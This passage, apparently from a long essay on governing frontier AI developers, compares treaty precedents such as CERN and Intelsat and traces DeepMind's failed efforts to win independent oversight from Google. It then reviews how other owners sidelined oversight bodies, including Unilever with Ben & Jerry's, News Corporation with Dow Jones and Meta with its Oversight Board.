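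An AI treaty would face the same dispute over who goes first. Either China would have to stop frontier training before knowing whether the American-led project would share anything, or the United States would have to share its lead before knowing whether China had stopped. Large data centres are at least as visible as uranium plants, but a state that promised to give up a model could easily keep a secret copy. Private companies also want to sell AI, which was not true of bombs.

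CERN has brought scientists from many countries together since 1954. Each member state has one vote in its council, and few countries could afford its machines on their own. An AI project could share these features. But CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so members have little to gain by stealing from it. CERN never had to stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator, and the United States built several. A laboratory with secret results and a legal monopoly would need enforcement powers that CERN has never had.

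Intelsat is a closer parallel in one respect, because its leading member, the United States, had a large enough technical lead in communications satellites to go ahead alone. It chose to cooperate because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that served mainly rich countries. The founding agreement came in 1964, only two years after an American law committed the country to a global system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

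The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After a deadlock of 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay these but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

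The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. New terms in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Forethought's history suggests that the United States might accept a similar bargain for AI, giving up later influence in return for control over the early decisions. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. If AI that improves itself made the lead grow, the United States would have less reason to keep its promise, and its allies would have less power to enforce it.

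Intelsat also did not need to suppress its rivals, because nobody feared that a second satellite network would cause a global catastrophe. The Soviet Union started a competing system in 1971, armed forces had their own satellites, and regional networks and undersea cables later took much of the business before the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The members wanted Intelsat to go as fast as possible, so its history doesn't show whether partners with money at stake would agree to halt their own project.

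### What governments have done

Governments have been more willing to use the names of these precedents than to copy their structures. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres and described the plan as "akin to a CERN for AI". The centres are meant to let many European companies and scientists train their own models, which would add developers instead of replacing them with a single project.

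In November 2025 President Trump signed an order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into one AI research platform, with help from private companies. It does not merge the frontier developers or forbid anyone from training a model.

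In June 2025 Bostrom knew of no frontier AGI project controlled by a national government or an international organisation. By November 2026 the American government had still not merged the country's leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own investors, released their own models and answered to their own boards.

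## DeepMind's negotiations with Google, 2013 to 2021

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, spent much of 2013 negotiating its sale to Google, which bought the company in January 2014. They spent most of the next seven years asking Google to give up some of its control over DeepMind. They wanted a committee, agreed with Google, to decide what happened to the most powerful AI DeepMind built.

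### The conditions of sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He reconsidered when much larger companies began to bid for researchers. In late 2012 Google paid $44 million to win an auction for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. DeepMind had dropped out early. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report based on more than 80 interviews, Hassabis then decided he had no choice but to sell. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, thinks he did, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games.

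Both may be right, because DeepMind could afford its staff but might still have lost them. The journalist Parmy Olson, who wrote a book about DeepMind and OpenAI, told the podcast Keen On America that big technology companies were offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times their salaries.

The founders set two conditions for a buyer. It could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI that DeepMind built. Facebook refused these conditions. Olson puts Facebook's first offer at $800 million and Google's at $650 million, so the sellers gave up $150 million, nearly a fifth of Facebook's offer. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, partly supports this account. He did not know the details, but he told The Guardian (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*)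 that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

The discount is good evidence that the founders were sincere. But it didn't make Google's promise a credible commitment, because once Google owned the company, it lost nothing by neglecting the board.

Accounts differ on how much power Google had promised the board. Tallinn thought it would "oversee and consult" on DeepMind's work, which sounds advisory. Hodson's source, who knew the transaction, described a much stronger board, established under an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two sides had signed in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drew up the agreement, which gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and prevented Google from taking over the intellectual property on its own. Another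 source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer questions about the agreement.

Even if Hodson's source was right, the agreement had a serious weakness. The board would take control of AGI, but developers usually improve their systems in steps, and people disagree about which step counts as AGI. Google could use each system in its products and learn from it while maintaining that AGI was still years away. If the board had to wait for AGI, it would also have no say over the training runs that led to it.

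The founders would also have had trouble enforcing the agreement, since they would have had to sue Google, their own employer. Outsiders could not put much pressure on Google either, because neither company published the terms or named the board's members.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met on August 14, 2015, in a conference room beside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale. Google sent its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The investor Reid Hoffman and the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied risks to humanity's survival, also attended.

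*Ego, Fear and Money* (ABS News Service, 2023), a longer version of the Times report, describes the discussion. DeepMind's founders said they were pushing ahead but knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could spread disinformation and destroy so many jobs that the public would turn on Google, which would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

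The board never met again. It had apparently not been asked to approve or refuse anything, so its members could disagree about the future of work without affecting DeepMind's plans. The three Google executives who attended gained no new power because they already controlled DeepMind, and the outsiders had none.

Musk's presence gave Google a good reason not to call a second meeting. He was already discussing a rival laboratory, and by the end of the year he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. To oversee DeepMind seriously, the board would have needed its founders to describe their unreleased work, and two board members would have been free to use that information to help a competitor. The founders had wanted well-informed people from outside Google, but many of the people who understood AI well in 2015 had a financial stake in it.

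In January 2016 Hassabis told a reporter that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its current purpose was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson said that outside experts needed time to catch up with the field. Bostrom defended the slow pace to The Guardian, saying that a board concerned with long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. He also could not think of another small company that had set up a mechanism to control how its buyer used its inventions. But the board had met only once in the three years since the sale, which is hard to explain by care alone. Olson goes further, saying that the ethics board "never actually happened", which is fair if she means an independent board with power over AGI.

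### A board of nine

Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google had announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet. Page would run Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai would run Google. This gave DeepMind's founders an opening, because a company could now belong to Alphabet without being part of Google.

Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, gives the fullest account of what the founders did next. Their campaign for independence was called Project Mario. Its central proposal was a nine-member board, known as the 3-3-3 board, with three seats each for DeepMind, its owner Alphabet and independent outsiders. Alphabet would no longer have been able to decide matters alone, because either side would have needed outside support to outvote the other.

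By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contracts and usually doesn't commit anyone to completing it. DeepMind's standing was very high at the time because AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March, about a decade earlier than most researchers had expected.

Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products. When Google bought DeepMind, its best-known achievement was a system that played old Atari games, and an unusual board for such a company might not have restricted Google much. By 2016 Google relied on machine learning for search, translation and advertising, and expected to rely on it much more. Under the 3-3-3 board, Pichai might have needed the consent of six people from outside Alphabet's leadership to use some of his company's most important technology.

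Page could have overruled him, since Page was Alphabet's chief executive and he and Brin controlled a majority of its votes through a special class of shares. Olson says Page had a close bond with Hassabis and trusted him to work independently. But DeepMind's founders needed Page to overrule the executive he had just chosen to run Google, and there is no sign that he did.

### The plan to walk away

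The founders also prepared to leave. Mallaby reports that they hoped to raise $5 billion from outside investors and that Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, and at that rate $5 billion would have lasted between seven and eight years. The money would probably have run out sooner, because a new company would have needed its own computers and would have lost Alphabet as a customer. DeepMind billed Alphabet's companies £54 million for its services in 2017.

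The founders' threat to leave depended almost entirely on the staff. Google owned DeepMind's code, patents and name, so the founders could take only the people who chose to follow them. Many might have followed, since Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. Hodson suggests that Google would rather have them work for it at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple.

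Google could weaken the threat by paying people to stay. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, it raised their salaries and stock awards and those of their staff, according to ABS News Service, and they stayed. As a hypothetical example, suppose Google gave 300 researchers an extra $1 million each in shares, spread over four years. That would cost $75 million a year, far less than the damage from losing them, and anyone who left early would forfeit part of the award. DeepMind's actual spending on staff in 2017 was £200 million.

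The founders had money at stake too. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock from the sale was worth around £100 million. A source close to the company told him that Alphabet had added two years to the time the founders had to stay to receive their full payment. Hodson doubted that money would decide whether Hassabis stayed, who seemed to care about it mainly as a way to pursue his work. But his work also gave him a reason to stay, because nobody else was offering him as much computing power.

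### A company without shareholders

In June 2017 the founders told staff they planned to split DeepMind from Google and make it a "global interest company". No such legal category exists, so they intended to use an existing British form, the company limited by guarantee, which is common among charities and clubs.

A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. If DeepMind had become one, Alphabet could not have used shares to replace its directors. This would have removed the weakness that brought down the invented panel at Larkmoor, whose owner replaced the panelists who had voted to stop a model. But members of such a company normally appoint and remove its directors, so the founders still had to decide who the members would be. If Alphabet were the only member, it could replace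 the directors much as before.

The new company would also have had no shares to sell to investors, and its research was expensive and brought in little money. Under a 2018 term sheet meant to solve this problem, DeepMind was to receive $15 billion over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019.

The size of the offer suggests that Alphabet took the idea seriously for a time, although nobody had to pay anything until both sides signed a contract. The founders had told their staff to expect a separation, but could not carry it out themselves. Google still owned DeepMind and paid its bills during the talks, and it lost nothing by waiting.

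Google also showed that it could easily take back part of DeepMind. In November 2018 it announced that DeepMind's health division, which had its own review panel, would move to Google. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

### The end of the talks

In late April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to gain more autonomy was over. Olson broke the news in the Wall Street Journal on May 21. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Google had called off the talks. The founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Singh (2021) adds in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the founders had also suggested separating only part of DeepMind from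 Google.

Hassabis said that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, which reviewed new projects and products across Google. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member and that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join. DeepMind could therefore make its views known to the council, but Google executives would have most of the votes. It remained unclear what had happened to the original Ethics Board, which reportedly had control over AGI.

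Mallaby's account relies heavily on the founders, and people who lose a long negotiation may remember an offer as firmer than it was. Olson's report for the Journal is a useful check because it came out soon after the talks ended, five years before his book. It supports his main claims that the talks lasted for years, that the founders wanted something like a nonprofit, and that Google ended the negotiations. The Times separately supports his account of the 2017 attempt to leave. The details of the 3-3-3 board, the $5 billion target and the $15 billion term sheet are less certain because they rest mainly on Mallaby.

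DeepMind's statement was milder than either account. A spokesperson quoted in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* said the company had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. The statement does not contradict the Journal, but it omits that DeepMind had asked for more independence and Google had refused.

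### Why DeepMind's position weakened

DeepMind had its strongest position before the sale, when Google needed the founders' signatures. From 2014 on, the founders needed Google's.

| Stage | What DeepMind could threaten | What Google stood to lose | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, 2013–14 | To sell to Facebook or stay independent | A leading team of AI researchers | The founders and their investors, until they signed |
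| Ethics board, 2015 | To complain or resign | Some goodwill among researchers | Google's leaders |
| 3-3-3 board, 2016 | To resign after the triumph of AlphaGo | Famous researchers, or else control of AI that its products might need | Page, over Pichai's objection |
| Walk-away plan, 2017 | To leave with staff and outside money | Researchers, but not their code | Investors and each employee, who could refuse to follow |
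| Term sheet, 2018 | To revive the plan to leave | Researchers if it refused; $15 billion and much of its control if it agreed | Alphabet's leaders |
| End of talks, 2021 | To resign | Some of its best scientists | Pichai, now head of both Google and Alphabet |

DeepMind's success made independence harder for its founders to negotiate. AlphaGo and later AlphaFold made its scientists more famous and harder to replace, but the two systems also led Google to believe that DeepMind might produce something enormously valuable, so Google became less willing to let the company go. In 2014 the founders were asking for control of an invention that might never exist. By 2021 Pichai was calling AI the key to Google's future, and Alphabet had invested billions of dollars in it.

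Google also had AI researchers outside DeepMind, and in 2017 a team of them published the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use. Losing DeepMind would still have hurt Google, but the company would have kept a group that could build powerful AI.

Finally, DeepMind lost its most important ally in December 2019, when Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai replaced him. Pichai, who had objected to the 3-3-3 board, now ran both Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis no longer had a sympathetic superior to appeal to.

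### Google's reasons

Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense given how much Google had invested in the lab. This is a strong argument, because Google had paid $650 million for the whole company and then covered losses that other owners might not have tolerated. Alphabet's directors also owed a duty to its shareholders, who could reasonably ask why they should pay for research that Alphabet could not direct. A Slashdot commenter on the Journal's story wrote that the founders had sold the company for Google's money and now wanted to be free again.

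The founders could answer that Google had accepted an ethics board as part of the deal. If that promise was why Google could buy DeepMind for less than Facebook offered, Google should not have treated the board as a favour it could withdraw. But this argument supports the original ethics board more than it supports Project Mario, in which the founders made a much bigger request for an entirely new legal structure and $15 billion.

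Google had also been a fairly generous owner. Olson says Google left DeepMind alone in the early years, and Hodson, writing five years after the sale, found that it had not interfered much. Axios notes that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do long-range research without worrying much about revenue. An independent DeepMind would have needed to satisfy investors or sell products, and that pressure might have made it less careful.

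Pichai's concern about Google's products looks even more justified in hindsight. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google feared for its search business. In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). If Google had signed the 2018 deal, it would have faced the most serious threat to its business in years while some of its best researchers worked for a separate company, and it might have needed a board's permission to use their work.

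Someone worried about superintelligence could use the same example to defend the founders, because Google was in a hurry in 2023 and an independent check would have mattered most then. The two sides disagreed partly about what the danger was. Pichai's job was to keep Google from losing to its competitors, while the founders wanted a board because they feared what competitors might do to each other.

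The founders' plan also raised a question of legitimacy. They thought that a single company should not control AGI, but their alternative gave a great deal of power to nine people whom the public had not chosen. Governments can regulate Google, and shareholders can sue it. A company without shareholders would still have had to obey the law, but fewer people could have challenged its board's decisions. The founders' best reply was that Page and Brin could already outvote all the other shareholders, so Google was not very accountable either.

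### Other explanations

Google's interests explain why it ended the talks, but not why they lasted so long or why the founders twice got as far as a term sheet. Olson attributes the outcome broadly to money. She thinks DeepMind and OpenAI both began with humanitarian aims but needed so much computing power that they had to join large technology companies, and their plans for governance failed under those companies' influence. This explains the final result well but the 2018 term sheet less well, because AI was already valuable by then and Google still considered an expensive form of independence.

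Page and Brin, the controlling shareholders, may have been too distant from the talks. They had enough votes to create a new structure for DeepMind or reject one at once. If they did neither, the founders and Pichai could negotiate for years without a final answer. The timing fits, since the talks ended about sixteen months after Pichai took over Alphabet. This explanation suggests that the founders relied too heavily on Page's sympathy and did not get a binding contract while he was in charge. But a more attentive Page might have refused them sooner. In 2015 he had called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, so he did not share the founders' fears about AI.

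Conflicts among the founders may also have weakened their case for independence. According to Olson, DeepMind removed Suleyman from his management role after it hired an outside lawyer to investigate allegations of bullying. He went on leave and then became a vice president at Google. His departure left DeepMind without one of the three people who had argued for independence, and it may have made Google less willing to trust DeepMind to govern itself. But it can't be the main reason the negotiations failed, because Pichai had raised his objection in 2016, well before Suleyman left.

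The founders also kept changing the design. They moved from an ethics board for AGI to a board of nine, then to a company limited by guarantee, and considered separating only part of DeepMind. Each version required Google to give up something different, so agreement on one did not settle the next. Google's only strong reason to finish the deal was the fear that researchers would leave. A simpler request, such as an outside veto over a short list of dangerous uses, might have had a better chance because Google would have given up less.

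Google's interest in keeping control probably mattered most. The other explanations mainly help explain why DeepMind failed to get something binding in 2014 or 2016, when control was less valuable.

### Would the 3-3-3 board have worked?

If Alphabet had signed the 2016 term sheet and created the board of nine, the board would have done fairly well on information, the first of the four conditions, because three of its members would have come from DeepMind and known its work. The independent members would have depended on what those three told them, unless the board also had its own staff and the right to question DeepMind's engineers. The founders might have been open about most things and still presented their own research in a favourable light.

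The board's authority would have depended on how the members divided. If five of the nine votes were enough to decide, the outcomes would look like this:

- DeepMind wants to stop a project and Alphabet wants to continue. Each has three votes and needs two of the three independents.
- Alphabet wants to stop and DeepMind wants to continue. The independents again decide.
- DeepMind and Alphabet both want to continue. They have six votes, and the independents cannot stop them even if all three object.

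The design would therefore have protected DeepMind from Alphabet much better than it protected the public from the two companies acting together. In a close race with OpenAI, DeepMind's scientists and Alphabet's executives might well have agreed to hurry. A rule requiring at least two independent members to approve the riskiest training runs would have solved this, but Alphabet would have found it even harder to accept.

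The board would also have covered only DeepMind. Google Brain could have continued its work without the board's consent, and Google owned the computers that DeepMind used. If the board had stopped a DeepMind project, Google could have asked Brain to build something similar. The main effect might have been to move the work to people with less oversight.

Only the three outsiders had much chance of being independent. DeepMind's members would have wanted their research to succeed, and they owned stock. Alphabet's members would have represented the owner. Musk and Hoffman had shown that even outsiders would need strict rules against investing in rivals. Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion to help DeepMind leave would have made him a poor judge of a dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet, even if he meant well.

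How long the 3-3-3 board could have lasted would have depended on who filled DeepMind's three seats. If the seats belonged to the founders personally, one of them would have gone with Suleyman when he moved to Google. If they belonged to whoever ran DeepMind, Alphabet could have gained control of them by changing DeepMind's management. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026). Instead of appointing another chief executive, Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, in charge of daily operations, reporting directly to him. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes DeepMind engineers who saw this as a further loss of independence. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep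 its separate leadership and research autonomy. If DeepMind's seats had belonged to its management, a similar change could have given Alphabet influence over six of the board's nine votes without anyone amending the agreement.

The global interest company would have been harder to take over, provided that Alphabet did not control its membership, but easier to deprive of money. Its $15 billion was meant to last ten years, but the cost of frontier AI rose so fast that OpenAI projected losses of $14 billion for 2026 alone. DeepMind would have had to go back to Alphabet or find other investors long before the money was due to run out. Even if it had stayed within its budget, the funding would have ended in about 2028. If DeepMind had come close to AGI around that time, it would have been asking Alphabet for more money just as its board faced the decision the founders had wanted a board to make.

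## Advisory panels and guarantees given by buyers

DeepMind never got its 3-3-3 board, so nobody knows how Google would have treated a board that opposed it. Other companies' oversight bodies have operated. Some could only advise the company or publish opinions, which it was free to ignore. Others were negotiated committees with rights written into a contract of sale.

A written right is worth little unless someone is entitled to sue over it, can pay lawyers, and can get a ruling before the owner has done what the contract forbids. Advisers have no such right, so they depend on persuasion and the company's fear of bad publicity.

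### The DeepMind Health panel

When DeepMind launched its health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of independent reviewers. The panel had nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who became its chair. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually generous terms. Members signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak freely to the press. They chose their own topics and hired experts without asking DeepMind. They were unpaid but had a budget of £50,000 a year, and when they spent £59,315, DeepMind covered the difference.

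Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder in charge of its health work, appointed all nine members, though he had never worked with any of them.

The panel began with a controversy over patient records. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients, which DeepMind used to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. A law firm hired by the panel concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, which made any breach the hospital's responsibility. But the panel criticised DeepMind for an unclear original agreement and for doing too little to convince the public that Google would not get the records. It also hired a security firm to test DeepMind's systems, which found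 eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity.

Despite their access, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, Quartz reported. Some of the confusion may have come from DeepMind's reputation, since Streams did not use AI.

DeepMind acted on much of the advice. By the time of the second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), it had published more hospital contracts, hired a specialist in handling patient data, and replaced a button in Streams that doctors might have misunderstood. The panel was especially impressed by DeepMind's work with patients. These improvements were useful, but none required much of DeepMind or any concession from Google.

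### Brin's objection

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin objected to giving outsiders a platform, arguing that they use it for their own ends. The panel's second report gives his objection some support. The reviewers drew up twelve principles for DeepMind Health, which covered privacy and safety but also included paying the living wage, avoiding excessive profits and obeying the spirit of tax law. An executive could reasonably question whether tax policy was relevant to an app for kidney patients. The reviewers also said they made "no apology" for wanting other companies to raise their standards too.

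The reply is that public criticism was the panel's purpose. Suleyman wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and he wrote this before he had read what the reviewers said about him, according to *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017). A company that lets outsiders speak only when it agrees with them gains little credibility from their approval. The reviewers were also moderate, since both reports contain at least as much praise as criticism.

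### The question the panel could not settle

In June 2018 the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do. They were right to raise this problem, but could only recommend that DeepMind find ways to make its promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner.

The panel was also becoming less independent. Under new rules that it accepted, DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, had the final say on new members, so the person whose work the panel reviewed could refuse a reviewer he disliked. Reviewers also had to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which is reasonable because a company should have a chance to correct factual errors.

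Five months later, Google announced it would take over the Streams team. The panel closed, and DeepMind said that a structure designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global effort. That may have been true, but Google could have designed a global panel before closing the British one. No contract required it to replace the panel or even consult the reviewers.

### Google's council of 2019

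Google's next attempt ended before the members met. On March 26, 2019, it announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council had no veto power. It was to meet four times that year, and Google would publish a summary of the discussions.

The members included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. Google also chose Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the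 council and said it could not function as the company had wanted.

Google had a reason to include a conservative, because AI would affect people of every political view and many of them would have had little trust in a council with only liberal members. The employees who objected thought Google was giving James influence over technology that could harm the people she opposed. Because the council could not decide anything, the employees risked little by attacking it and Google lost little by closing it, so neither side had much reason to compromise.

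### Ben & Jerry's after the sale to Unilever

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its political campaigns, had much firmer protection on paper. Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million and agreed to leave it with an independent board that had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and could make the final choice of chief executive after consulting the board. Stempel, in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, calls these freedoms uncommon for an acquired company.

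The arrangement lasted about two decades without a fight in court, longer than any oversight body at DeepMind survived. But Unilever had a commercial reason to tolerate the board, because Ben & Jerry's activism was part of its appeal to customers.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its owner, Unilever, got around the decision in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business, including the rights to the brand there, to a local businessman, Avi Zinger. Ben & Jerry's board sued within days. According to Fortune (2022), the board argued that the sale violated the merger agreement, which gave it authority to protect the brand. Both sides had an argument, because the sale was a financial decision that also overrode a moral one, and the contract did not clearly settle how to handle such a case.

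A judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. Zinger kept the business, and the ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank. In return, Unilever promised payments to Ben & Jerry's and to Palestinian almond farmers, among other things. The board later claimed that Unilever had failed to pay $4.5 million of the money.

The board went back to court in November 2024. It accused Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of President Trump and forcing out a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

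### How the owner replaced the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and the dispute moved from what the Ben & Jerry's board could say to who could sit on it. Magnum removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and introduced term limits that forced out two more directors. According to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025), Magnum gave three others until December 23 to complete training, accept the new rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge". Look's *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director* describes a court filing in which the directors alleged that Magnum also blocked their attempt to appoint a former employee. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum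 Feud* (2026) reported that the remaining two both had links to Magnum or Unilever.

Magnum's reasons had some merit. The term limit was nine years, and under British governance rules a director's independence comes into question after roughly the same period. Magnum says the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). In Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), Magnum accuses Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour. She has sued both companies for defamation, alleging that they tried to discredit her because she supports Palestinian rights.

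But Magnum counted the years that directors had already served toward the term limit. The limit would normally have replaced directors gradually, but it removed several at once while Magnum was being sued. The owner of the invented company Larkmoor misused its illness clause in much the same way.

The directors also had a narrower right to sue than they had thought. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in their lawsuit and part of an eighth. Stempel reports that Castel found the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missing payments.

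Five days later the company announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation, which had joined the lawsuit in March. Ben Cohen, one of the founders, said in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the appointments were improper and part of an attempt to undermine the social mission. A spokeswoman said the appointments gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required. The new directors know what happened to the people they replaced, but they may still prove independent, since *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have backgrounds in civil rights, free speech and social justice.

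In October 2026 the founders were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum, which would have to approve any deal, says the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reports that Cohen said all he could do was try to increase public pressure on Magnum. Although the sale 26 years earlier came with unusually strong guarantees, he was relying on public pressure, as an adviser with no guarantees would.

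### The special committee at Dow Jones

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation gave a narrower guarantee when it bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, for about $5 billion in 2007. The Bancroft family controlled most of the shareholder votes in Dow Jones, and some members feared that Murdoch would use the newspaper to promote his own interests. News Corporation therefore agreed to a special committee of five outsiders. The company needed the committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the *Journal*'s managing editor, the editor of its opinion pages, or the managing editor of Dow Jones's news agency. The committee could also publish its views in the *Journal*.

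The committee had a real veto over a short list of decisions. This was much easier to interpret than a duty to protect a social mission, because the committee had either approved an editor's dismissal or not.

The first test came in April 2008, four months after the purchase, when the new management made it clear to the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, that it wanted someone else. He agreed to resign in return for a large payment, and the committee found out only afterwards. It complained publicly that News Corporation should have come to it earlier, but Brauchli said he was leaving voluntarily, and the committee did not try to reverse his departure. A few weeks later it approved Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had brought over from *The Times* of London.

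News Corporation had avoided the veto without openly breaking the agreement, because the agreement covered dismissal and Brauchli had resigned. No committee could have made an editor stay, and an owner and an editor who cannot work together will have to part eventually. But the requirement for the committee's consent was meant to protect an editor who resisted the owner, and it didn't work if the editor accepted money to leave. Murdoch had given similar guarantees when he bought *The Times* in 1981, and its editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure about a year later.

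An AI developer could avoid a veto in much the same way. If an oversight body had to approve every release, the developer might call its new model a limited preview. If the body had to approve dismissing the head of safety, the developer could offer that person a generous settlement to resign.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board that began taking cases in October 2020. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. The trustees pay the members and can remove them for misconduct, but not because Meta dislikes their decisions.

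The Oversight Board reviews individual decisions about whether a post or account should stay up. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that Facebook could not suspend him indefinitely, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

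The board has no such power over the rest of Meta's business, so it cannot order Meta to drop a product, spend more on moderators or change the systems that determine what users see. It can recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but does not have to accept. In the Trump case, Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about how its design had affected the reach of Trump's posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily.

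By 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations. Meta reported that it had fully or partly implemented, or was making progress on, about three-quarters of them. That is a high figure for a body that can only recommend, but it comes largely from Meta's own reports and counts a small change in wording the same as a major reform. A company could therefore report a good score while rejecting the recommendations that would require it to change most.

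Meta's promise to obey the binding rulings is credible partly because each ruling requires so little of it. Meta can restore a post without giving up a product or a lead over its rivals, but a developer could lose both if its frontier training run were vetoed.

### Which rights mattered

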